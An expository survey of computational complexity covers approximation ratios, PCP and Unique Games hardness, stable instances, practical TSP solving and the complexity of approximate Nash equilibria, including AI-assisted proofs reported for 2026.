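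One of their examples is a sound recording that consists of 1,000 air pressures. If the logarithm of its probability is a quadratic polynomial, that polynomial has 501,501 coefficients. About 2,000 are enough if each pressure interacts directly only with its neighbours, and three are enough if the same rule also applies throughout the recording. Many processes also work in stages. A picture of a cat, for example, depends on the animal's shape and posture, then on the lighting and the camera. A network with many layers can undo such stages one at a time.

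This argument is about whether a small network can represent the right function. Lin and colleagues explicitly leave aside how quickly training can find it, and *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that how networks find such functions is the more interesting problem. Lin and colleagues also warn that data from a simple process can look very complicated if some variables are unobserved.

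Chen, Li and Li (2022), in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, proved that a simple process can generate data that standard methods cannot learn. The process is a small neural network with one hidden layer that transforms random numbers from a normal distribution. Each output depends on only about log d hidden units, where d is the number of inputs. The data look like noise in every direction except a hidden one, and even there, low powers of the data have the same averages as they would for noise.

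The result covers statistical query algorithms, which use data only through approximate averages. These include almost all popular learning methods, but not Gaussian elimination, for example. No polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can learn every such distribution, or even reliably tell each one from noise. Chen and colleagues chose networks whose distributions are hard to learn, and the processes found in nature may be easier. But anyone who infers learnability from simplicity has to say which simple processes occur in nature and why those are learnable.

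### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, conjectured in his Nobel lecture that a classical (non-quantum) learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". He explained why in a July 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Evolution has shaped living things, weathering has shaped mountains, and planets have kept only stable orbits. Hassabis calls this "survival of the stablest" and thinks it leaves patterns a network can learn and use to guide a search. He named factoring large numbers as a possible exception, since there may be no pattern to learn, and said that chaotic systems could also be difficult.

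The conjecture is hard to test because it does not define "nature" or "efficiently". For example, a phone that encrypts a message is a physical system. If its output counts as a natural pattern, the conjecture contradicts the assumptions behind modern cryptography. If it doesn't, testing the conjecture requires some way to tell which patterns count, other than whether a network can learn them.

A stable state also need not be optimal. A soap film can remain in the 30.8 cm tree although a shorter one exists, so a model can predict where the film will stop without finding the shortest tree. The conjecture could therefore be true of soap films, proteins and mountains without making any NP-hard optimization problem easy.

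In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says he suspects that P differs from NP, but that complexity theory does not normally consider how much computation goes into training a network beforehand. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved a theorem about this kind of preparation. They allowed an algorithm unlimited preparation for each input size, provided that what it stores has polynomial size, and showed that it could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time only if the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on top of NP, collapsed. Aaronson considers such a collapse almost as implausible as P = NP. Training can still help greatly on a narrower range of instances, or when approximate answers are enough, and Hassabis describes AlphaFold's answers as approximate.

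### Instances with a clear answer

Yonatan Bilu and Nati Linial asked in *Are stable instances easy?* (2009) whether an instance becomes easy if its best solution is clearly the best. They studied Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the largest possible total weight. An instance is γ-stable if its best division stays the only best one whenever each weight is multiplied by its own factor from 1 to γ.

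Suppose that A and B have a connection of weight 5, B and C one of weight 4, and A and C one of weight 1. Any division into two groups leaves at least one connection uncut, so the best division keeps A and C together and cuts the other two connections, for a total weight of 9. If the weight between A and C grows from 1 to 4, keeping B and C together is equally good. The instance is therefore γ-stable for every γ below 4.

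Bilu and Linial found a polynomial-time algorithm for instances with γ above √(Δn), where n is the number of points and Δ the largest number of connections at any point. With a million points and Δ = 100, the best division must survive changes by a factor of 10,000. *Bilu–Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut* (Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) lowered the requirement to a constant times √(log n) log log n, which for a million points is about ten times the constant. Its algorithm either finds the best division or proves that the instance is not stable enough.

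Clustering needs less stability. The k-median problem is to choose k centres that minimise the sum of the distances from each data point to its nearest centre. Maria-Florina Balcan and Yingyu Liang gave an efficient algorithm for data whose best clustering stays the best when each distance is stretched by any factor up to 1 + √2 (about 2.41). Haris Angelidakis and colleagues lowered the factor to 2 in 2017. By comparison, the smoothed analysis of the knapsack problem needs only a tiny margin between the best and second-best selections.

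In *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions*, Ben-David (2015) examined whether such results support the idea, which Roughgarden finds plausible, that clustering is hard only when it does not matter. He concluded that it was "still far from being formally substantiated". If the clusters are round and have the same radius, a factor of 2.41 requires their centres to be at least 3.4 radii apart. Other conditions are much stricter. One guarantee, for a variant of the k-means method, requires neighbouring centres to be at least 200 times as far apart as the average point is from its own centre. Another requires almost every point to be closer to its own centre than to the next by at least 20 times the average distance between a point and its own centre.

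These conditions are also hard to check in advance, because they refer to the best clustering, which is NP-hard to find. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) offers a condition that users can check on the clustering they obtain. If the gaps between clusters are large enough, the clustering must be optimal. But the paper concedes that such large gaps are as unrealistic as those Ben-David criticised.

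Real data may still be easy for reasons that nobody has proved. But the argument also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because many instances are worth solving even though they have no clear best answer. For example, a delivery company benefits from a short route even if a thousand others are almost as short.

### Which problems people pose

High success rates can also result from how researchers choose problems. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems are easy, and researchers attempt 80% of the easy ones but 5% of the hard ones. They then attempt 80 easy problems and 45 hard ones. If they solve all 80 easy problems and none of the hard ones, their success rate is 64%, although only 10% of the 1,000 problems are easy.

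Hassabis says DeepMind makes such a choice, looking for problems with a huge space of possibilities, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator to learn from. This is sensible research policy, but it means the problems solved by AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo are not a random sample of those found in nature. People also make instances easier before solving them, for example by writing programs whose control-flow graphs have small treewidth.

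Not every problem in society allows such a choice. A university has to schedule the courses, teachers and rooms it has, and its planners often accept a workable timetable without knowing whether a better one exists. Chip designers have to place the components a circuit needs. In 1961 Leon Steinberg published an early version of this problem, in which 34 computer components had to go into 36 positions with as little wiring as possible. Nathan Brixius and Kurt Anstreicher found a provably optimal placement only 40 years later. Modern chips have billions of transistors, so designers settle for good layouts.

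Code breaking is a counterexample to more of the argument that structure makes problems easy. Multiplying two large primes is very simple, the product has only one factorization, and finding it can be extremely valuable. Yet factoring one 250-digit product in 2020 took about 2,700 years of processor time. The factorization is not stable, though, since changing one digit of the product usually changes its factors completely.

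To test whether instances are easy because of their source or because people select the easy ones, researchers can fix a list of instances before anyone knows which are solvable, and count abandoned ones as failures. Success rates should stay high if the source produces easy instances and fall if people had been selecting them. Researchers can also check whether an instance becomes harder when they remove the suspected structure but keep the size the same, for example by shuffling a protein's amino acids. They can also measure the structure directly, and Ben-David recommends testing clustering conditions on representative data from many fields. The evidence so far is mixed. Treewidth is often too large to be useful in real datasets, and community structure in industrial formulas predicts running times but does not explain them.

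Proteins do well by these standards. Random sequences usually fail to fold properly, so the structure of natural ones matters. The organisers of the competition that AlphaFold won chose the test proteins, and predictors did not see the answers beforehand. Some selection remained, because the organisers could use only proteins whose shapes experimenters had managed to determine. DeepMind also chose which problem to work on, so AlphaFold's success is much better evidence about proteins than about natural problems in general.

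## Approximation guarantees, their proven limits and typical results

A delivery company that accepts a short route instead of the shortest one may want to know how much longer its route could be. An approximation ratio bounds this gap on every instance. An algorithm has ratio α if the value of its answer is always at least α times the optimum for a maximisation problem, or at most α times the optimum for a minimisation problem, where α is at least 1. This section considers algorithms that run in polynomial time.

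Vertex Cover has a simple approximation algorithm. To remove every clash from a diary, it picks any clash, cancels both appointments, and repeats until no clashes remain. The chosen clashes share no appointments, so any solution must cancel at least one appointment for each of them. The algorithm cancels two for each, so its ratio is 2. The proof compares the answer with a lower bound on the optimum, so it doesn't require finding the optimum itself.

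### The Goemans–Williamson algorithm

In Max-Cut, where the goal is to cut as many connections as possible between two groups of points, tossing a coin for each point cuts half of the connections on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm with a ratio of about 0.878. It has three steps:

1. Give each point a label, +1 or −1, according to its group. A connection between points i and j then contributes (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to the cut, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they are the same.
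2. Replace each label by an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and replace xᵢxⱼ by the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Find the arrangement of arrows with the largest total. This is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program, and an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time to any desired precision.
3. Choose a random hyperplane through the origin, and put the points whose arrows lie on one side of it into one group and the rest into the other.

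Labels are the special case in which all arrows lie along one line, so the total in step 2, called the value of the relaxation, is at least as large as the best cut.

A random hyperplane separates two arrows at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180, while their connection contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation. Both values are 0.5 at 90 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees. The ratio of the probability to the contribution is smallest at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742, the contribution is 0.845 and the ratio is 0.878. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) defines this constant as the minimum over all angles. The expected cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the value of the relaxation, and so at least 0.878 times the optimum.

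In a ring of five points, the best cut contains four of the five connections, because the two groups cannot alternate all the way around an odd ring. In the relaxation's best arrangement, the arrows lie in a plane and neighbours are 144 degrees apart. Each connection contributes 0.905, so the relaxation has a value of about 4.52, and the guarantee is 0.878 × 4.52, or about 3.97. But a random hyperplane cuts each connection with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the expected number of connections cut is exactly 4. Since no cut contains more than four, the algorithm finds an optimal cut every time.

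The guarantee also improves when the relaxation's value is close to the total number of connections. For example, if that value is 99.9% of the total, the expected cut contains at least 98% of the connections.

### How the PCP theorem creates a gap

An ordinary NP-hardness proof does not rule out good approximations. A reduction might turn every "no" instance into a formula in which some assignment satisfies all but one of a million clauses. An algorithm guaranteed only to satisfy 99% as many clauses as the best assignment cannot distinguish such a formula from a satisfiable one.

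The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s, supplies the missing gap. *2 to 2 Exposition* presents it in two equivalent forms. The first is that, for some constant β < 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction β of the clauses. The second is that every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a polynomial-size proof that a randomized checker can test by reading only a constant number of bits.

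Suppose the checker tosses so few coins that there are only polynomially many outcomes, and each outcome determines which three bits of the proof it reads. To turn this check into a formula, we introduce a variable for each bit of the proof and, for each outcome, a constraint that holds if the checker would accept. If the answer is "yes", a correct proof satisfies all the constraints. If the answer is "no", every attempted proof fails at least a fixed share of the tests, say 10%, so no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the constraints. An algorithm with a ratio above 0.9 could therefore tell the two cases apart. The hard part of proving the theorem is writing proofs so redundantly that any error affects a large share of the tests.

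Max-3-SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when each has exactly three literals. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of them on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any larger fraction, even for formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better approximation ratio than random assignment.

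He proved a similar result for equations such as x + y + z = 1, where only the parity of the sum matters. If all the equations can hold at once, Gaussian elimination finds a solution quickly. If only 99% of them can, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies 51%, while a random assignment satisfies half on average. A few wrong equations are enough to make Gaussian elimination fail, whereas in smoothed analysis a little noise in the data often makes a problem easier.

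### From knapsack to cliques

An agent can get as close as it likes to the optimum in the knapsack problem. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to fit on its own, and an error of 1% is acceptable. The agent rounds every value down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the largest value. Across all 100 items, this loses at most 1% of the largest value, which is at most 1% of the optimum. The rounded values add up to at most a million units, so the usual dynamic program needs about 100 million steps. Reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many steps.

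For Set Cover, the best possible ratio grows with the size of the instance. Suppose a city wants to build as few fire stations as possible so that each of n houses is within reach of one. The greedy algorithm repeatedly chooses the site that serves the most houses not yet served. If k stations are enough, some site serves at least 1/k of the remaining houses at each step, so after about k ln n choices none remain. With a million houses, the guarantee is about 14 times the minimum. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that guaranteeing a ratio of (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard for every fixed ε > 0.

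Almost no guarantee is possible for Clique. David Zuckerman, building on work by Håstad, proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish networks of n people that contain a group of n^(1−ε) mutual friends from networks where every group of mutual friends has at most n^ε members. For ε = 0.1 and a million people, these group sizes are about 250,000 and 4.

Independent Set is as hard to approximate as Clique, although solving it exactly is equivalent to solving Vertex Cover, which can be approximated within a factor of 2. If the smallest vertex cover of a network of 1,000 points contains 490 points, the other 510 form the largest independent set. An algorithm that guarantees a factor of 2 may return a cover of 980 points, which leaves an independent set of only 20.

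### The Unique Games Conjecture

For many problems, there was a gap between the best algorithm's guarantee and the best proven hardness limit. *Mathematics of Data Science*, a textbook from July 2026, gives 16/17 (about 0.941) as the NP-hardness limit for Max-Cut, well above the 0.878 that Goemans and Williamson achieved. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close this gap and many others.

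In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint pairs the values of one variable one-to-one with the values of another. For example, several people might each have to choose a day of the week, subject to constraints such as "Ben's day is two days after Anna's". Anna's choice leaves exactly one possibility for Ben, and Ben's leaves exactly one for Anna. Max-Cut is a unique game with k = 2, whose constraints require connected points to have different values.

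If all the constraints can hold together, the game is easy. The agent tries each day for Anna and follows the constraints from person to person. If a few constraints are wrong, this method can fail badly, because one wrong step changes every choice that depends on it. The Unique Games Conjecture is the following statement:

The unique games conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a number k such that, for unique games with k values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε.

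With ε = 0.01, the task is to distinguish instances where at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from those where at most 1% can. Each variable needs at least 100 possible values, because with k values a random assignment satisfies a fraction 1/k of the constraints on average.

### The proofs of 2026

OpenAI proved the conjecture with an internal model and released the proof on October 6, 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, reports that the version in the proof-checking language Lean fills 475 files, covers the full statement, and reproves the PCP theorem and Håstad's result on equations.

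Like earlier proofs of this kind, the proof stores possible answers in long, redundant tables and tests a table by comparing entries. The test must accept correct tables almost always and reject tables that do not correspond to any answer. OpenAI's model found a new code for the tables and a way of choosing which entries to compare that together meet both requirements. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction "alien craziness" in messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*. The original proof is so hard to read that Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*).

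Dor Minzer of MIT began to hear rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11, and he and two colleagues then rushed to publish a major result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Their paper, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026), is about games in which each value on one side of a constraint is compatible with four values on the other. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which all the constraints can hold from games in which at most a fraction ε can. The Unique Games theorem does not imply this, because unique games are easy when all the constraints can hold.

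One consequence is that, even if a network can be coloured with three colours, it is NP-hard to find a colouring with any fixed number of colours. Previously, this had been proved only for up to five colours. OpenAI's release also contains a proof of this result and of the stronger version for 2-to-1 games.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* proves several famous applications of the conjecture without using unique games. The table compares the limits known before September 2026 with the present ones.

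| Problem | Best known guarantee | NP-hard before | NP-hard now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | above 0.941 | above 0.878 |
| Vertex Cover | 2 | below 1.41 | below 2 |
| Colouring a 3-colourable network of n points | slightly under n^0.2 colours | 5 colours | any fixed number |

So the simple rule of cancelling both appointments has the best possible constant ratio, unless P = NP.

Min-UnCut is the problem of minimising the number of connections inside the two groups. It has the same best division as Max-Cut, but no constant ratio is possible unless P = NP. If the best division leaves 0.1% of the connections uncut, the Goemans–Williamson guarantee allows about 2%. The share of connections cut, about 98%, is then close to the maximum of 99.9%, but the number left uncut is about 20 times the minimum.

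### Raghavendra's theorem

In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the Max-Cut results to every constraint satisfaction problem in which the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Each such problem has a standard semidefinite relaxation. The ratio of an instance's true optimum to the value of its relaxation is 4/4.52, or about 0.884, for Max-Cut on the ring of five points. The lowest such ratio over all instances is the problem's integrality ratio. Raghavendra proved that an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the integrality ratio and that doing better is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

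Since the conjecture is now a theorem, any instance with a gap between optimum and relaxation gives a hardness result. For example, the ring of five points shows that guaranteeing more than 0.884 of the optimum for Max-Cut is NP-hard.

The theorem does not provide the value of the integrality ratio, which can be difficult to calculate. Max-SAT, where clauses can have any length, is an example. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, start from an instance by Eran Halperin and Uri Zwick with two large families of variables, X and Y, and three kinds of clauses:

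- "not x", with a total weight of 17
- three variables from X or one negated variable from Y, with a total weight of 30
- four variables from Y, with a total weight of 12.

The relaxation gives each clause a probability distribution over the values of its variables. These distributions must agree with a single set of vectors on individual variables and pairs, but they need not come from one overall assignment. They can satisfy every longer clause with probability 1 and each "not x" clause with probability 0.77, for a total weight of 55.1. The best assignment makes about 34% of X and 44% of Y true and satisfies a weight of 48.2. The ratio is 0.8756, slightly above 7/8, so this instance does not rule out a 7/8 guarantee.

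Brakensiek and colleagues, with the help of an OpenAI model, lowered the ratio to 0.8734 by adding clauses with three, five and nine literals. Together with the Unique Games theorem, this implies that Max-SAT is strictly harder to approximate than Max-3-SAT, unless P = NP. The best ratio anyone has proved for an algorithm is 0.7968. Raghavendra's algorithm would do as well as possible, but it is far from practical because it has to try nearly every rounding method in a very large family.

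### Hardness proofs that AlphaEvolve found

Before 2026, researchers often proved such limits with gadgets. A gadget is a small network that replaces one equation from Håstad's problem, built so that its best cut is larger when the equation holds. The larger this difference is relative to the gadget's size, the stronger the hardness result. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) searched for gadgets with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps those that score well.

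For Max-4-Cut, which allows four groups instead of two, AlphaEvolve's gadget lowered the NP-hardness limit from 0.9883 to 0.987. The gadget has 19 variables with four possible values each, so a complete check covers about 275 billion combinations. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checking program to run about 10,000 times faster, but Nagda and colleagues still confirmed the final gadgets by brute force. For Max-3-Cut, the new limit of 0.9649 was the best from a gadget, but earlier work using other methods had already proved a stronger limit of 16/17 (about 0.941). In November 2026, *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* presented further gadgets, also found by an AI system.

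Raghavendra's Unique Games theorem makes some of this searching unnecessary. For example, when five points that are all connected to one another are divided into four groups, at least two points must share a group, so the best division cuts nine of the ten connections. The relaxation has a value of 9.375, which gives a ratio of 9/9.375 = 0.96. By the theorem, this ratio is already a stronger limit for Max-4-Cut than 0.987.

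The travelling salesman problem is not a constraint satisfaction problem of Raghavendra's kind. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to study the version in which distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour less than 111/110 times as long as the shortest, which is about 0.9% longer. The previous limit was 117/116. Christofides's algorithm guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest.

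### Tours within a tenth of a percent

In practice, tours are much better than you would expect from either number. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents the largest road-map instance solved to proven optimality. The optimal tour takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun ran his heuristic LKH, which improves tours by local exchanges, and within an hour found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, less than four hours (0.09%) longer than the optimum. A day later he had merged 47 such tours into one that turned out to be optimal.

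The proof of optimality took about 44 years of processor time and was finished in March 2025. It used an integer program, which is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. Each possible leg of the tour has a variable that is 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if not. The solver first allows fractions, so a leg can be half used, and the shortest fractional solution gives a lower bound on the length of every tour. The solver then raises the bound by adding constraints that all real tours satisfy but the fractional solution violates. When this stops helping, it splits the problem into two cases, with and without a particular leg, and continues with each.

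Commercial integer-programming solvers such as Gurobi and IBM's CPLEX, which solved the linear programs for the Korean tour, use the same combination of relaxations, extra constraints and case splits on general problems in scheduling and logistics. They report the gap between their best solution and their bound while they run, and by default they stop when it falls below 0.01%. This gives an agent a guarantee for its own instance, so it does not have to rely on a worst-case ratio, although the gap may not close in reasonable time.

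Such bounds are useful even when the optimum can't be found. OR News (2023) mentions a tour of 2,079,471 points that is provably at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest. On 33 large instances from the TSPLIB collection, *ViTSP* (2025) reports average gaps of 0.31% for LKH and 0.34% for the exact solver Concorde under limited time. Its own method, in which a vision-language model selects regions of the map to improve, had an average gap of 0.24%.

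Max-Cut heuristics also do better than the threshold. On G1, a standard test network with 800 points and 19,176 connections, heuristics find a cut of 11,624 connections. The semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound of about 12,083, so this cut is at least 96% of the optimum.

The remaining 4% may come from a loose bound rather than a poor cut. Nagda and colleagues showed that, on random networks where every point has four connections, an efficient method can certify that no cut contains more than 91.6% of the connections. They also showed that, if a plausible conjecture holds, no efficient method can certify a bound below 91.1%. There is evidence that the true maximum is lower still. If so, a solver could find the best cut of such a network but have no efficient way to prove that it is the best.

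### Where the hard instances are

LKH found a tour within 0.09% of the optimum on the Korean map, although guaranteeing a tour within 0.9% on every instance is NP-hard. These results are compatible because the hardness threshold, like other worst-case theorems, doesn't establish how common hard instances are or whether any of them are road maps.

Some thresholds indicate what the hard instances look like. The 0.878 threshold for Max-Cut comes from networks in which it is hard to tell whether the best cut contains 84.5% of the connections or 74.2%. If an agent's network has a cut containing 99% of the connections, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm guarantees a ratio much better than 0.878.

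If no point has more than d connections, an algorithm by Buhai and colleagues beats 0.878 by an amount roughly proportional to 1/d. It slightly adjusts how the random hyperplane assigns each point to a side, according to where the arrows of the point's neighbours lie. They also proved that, under the Unique Games theorem and a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no efficient algorithm can beat 0.878 by more than this, up to logarithmic factors. The limit of 0.878 therefore applies only to classes of networks in which the number of connections per point has no upper limit.

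The hard instances a proof produces can also be enormous. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that takes about 2^(n^c) steps, where c approaches zero as the share of unsatisfiable constraints does. Aaronson, in *Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research*, pointed out that any NP-hardness proof must therefore turn formulas into much larger games. Otherwise, this algorithm would solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(n^0.99) steps, which even the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not achieve. In OpenAI's reduction, the game's size is the formula's size raised to a power, and *What the Machine Invented* notes that this exponent grows like a tower of powers as the permitted error shrinks. Even a short formula becomes a game too large for anyone to write down, though smaller hard games may exist.

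Measured results also have limits, because an instance that is easy for one program can be hard for another. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) compares LKH with EAX, a leading genetic algorithm, on two random maps of 500 cities. On one map, LKH found the shortest tour in all 30 runs and EAX found it in two. On the other, EAX found it in all 30 runs and LKH in four. An agent that can choose among heuristics may therefore benefit from running several.

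The size of an instance also does not predict how long a proof of optimality will take. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the tour of 49,687 British pubs took 557,271 subproblems and about 250 years of processor time, while the much larger Korean tour took 2,121 subproblems and 44 years. Between the two computations, the team had changed its methods to spend more time on each subproblem and so reduce their number. With only one instance of this size, the team could not tell whether the new methods were better or the Korean map happened to be easier.

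## Equilibria that agents can compute

Unlike planning a tour on a fixed map, playing a game involves choices whose value depends on what the other players choose, and they adjust in turn. The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The game of Chicken is a small example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives the row driver's payoff first.

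| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, neither gains by changing, so there are two equilibria of this kind, one for each driver going straight. In a third, the drivers use mixed strategies, which are probabilities over actions. Each swerves with probability 2/3, so the other gets 4.67 on average from either action. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, but his proof gives no fast way to find one.

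### The end of a line

The class PPAD is defined by one search problem. There are 2ⁿ points, each labelled with n bits, and arrows connect some of them. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. Given any point, two small circuits compute where its outgoing arrow leads and where its incoming arrow comes from. One known point has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another point with exactly one arrow.

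Such a point must exist. The path from the known point can never return to a point it has visited, because that point would then have one incoming arrow too many. There are finitely many points, so the path must end. But with n = 50 it may be a quadrillion steps long, and nobody knows a general method for computing the end directly from the circuits. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to this one.

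Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson's 1964 algorithm finds one by following the kind of path that defines PPAD. The path runs along the edges of polytopes, much as in the simplex method. The algorithm is usually fast, but in 2004 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games on which it takes exponentially many steps. Since an equilibrium always exists, the problem can't be NP-hard unless every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof, which most researchers doubt.

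### Two players and noisy payoffs

For payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own. As *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding one is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then proved a stronger theorem:

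Finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player is PPAD-complete when ε = 1/n^c, for every constant c > 0.

This hardness result also extends to smoothed analysis, which adds slight noise to an adversary's input. If noise changes each payoff by at most σ, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-approximate equilibrium of the original, because the payoffs from staying and from deviating each change by at most σ. An algorithm whose running time on noisy games was polynomial in n and 1/σ would therefore solve the problem in the theorem. So two-player Nash does not have polynomial smoothed complexity unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. In 2020 Shant Boodaghians and colleagues proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even if the noise does not shrink as the game grows.

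Panagiota Panagopoulou and Paul Spirakis showed that if all payoffs in a game are random and independent with the same mean, choosing each of n actions with equal probability is very likely to be a √(ln n / n)-approximate equilibrium. When players do this, each action's average payoff is close to the mean, so a player gains little by preferring one. With 10,000 actions, the error is 0.03. Games that people care about rarely have payoffs like these.

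### Larger errors

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is easier when ε is a constant such as 0.1.

1. Draw k actions at random from y, and let the column player choose evenly among them instead of using y.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, this changes the payoff of any given row action by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).
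3. If k is greater than 2 ln(2n)/ε², these probabilities add up to less than 1 over all n row actions. Some sample therefore changes none of the payoffs by more than ε/2.
4. Replace x by a sample in the same way. Every action in it was a best response to y, so it is within ε of the best response to the column player's sample. The same holds with the players exchanged.

An algorithm can therefore try all pairs of samples with O(log n / ε²) actions each, which takes n^(O(log n / ε²)) steps. This running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only like log n. It is still impractically long. With a million actions per player and ε = 0.1, each sample has 2,902 actions and there are more than 10^17,000 pairs.

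A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of 1/2 in three steps. The row player picks any action a, the column player finds a best response b to it, and the row player finds a best response c to b. The column player then plays b, and the row player plays a or c with equal probability. Since c is a best response to b, and b is a best response to a, each player plays a best response at least half of the time and so loses at most 1/2 on average.

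Better algorithms lowered the error to 0.3393 by 2008 and to just above 1/3 by 2023. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof of its guarantee.

For symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs, Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, achieved an error of about 0.293. They start with an auxiliary zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and solve it by linear programming. One auxiliary player chooses a strategy x for the original game and loses the difference between the most that any strategy can earn against x and the least that x can earn. If the value of this game is at most ε, both original players can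 use x and be within ε of a best response. If the value is larger, the other auxiliary player's solution provides a strategy that earns more than 2ε against itself. Since no payoff exceeds 1, deviating from that strategy gains less than 1 − 2ε. The two bounds are equal at ε = 1/3, and a series of small corrections lowers the error from there to about 0.293.

These errors are large, since a player whose payoffs range from 0 to 100 could be missing out on 31. But they are worst-case bounds, so an algorithm may do much better on a particular game.

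### What is left of the lower bound

In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved that the sampling algorithm is nearly optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD holds. For some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium then takes at least n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) steps, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The hypothesis concerns the end-of-a-line problem instead of 3-SAT. It states that the problem takes 2^n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is now the combined size of the two circuits.

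The PPAD version of the exponential time hypothesis narrowly survived the refutation of the ordinary version in October 2026. A 3-SAT formula can express that a point is the end of a line using a number of variables proportional to the size of the circuits, so the new SAT algorithms solve the end-of-a-line problem in slightly fewer than exponentially many steps. But they reduce the exponent by less than a factor of log n, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the PPAD version already allows for such savings. Rubinstein's bound still holds under its original assumption, but that assumption is harder to trust now that the ordinary hypothesis has been refuted.

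Another 2026 result, OpenAI's proof of a conjectured counterpart of the PCP theorem for PPAD (family 136 in the *OpenAI Math Collection*), strengthened the case for the bound. The conjecture, from *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015), is that in games with many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies with which all but a small fraction of the players are within a constant ε of a best response. OpenAI's reduction makes instances only slightly larger. Rubinstein had to prove his bound another way because no such theorem was available, as *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains.

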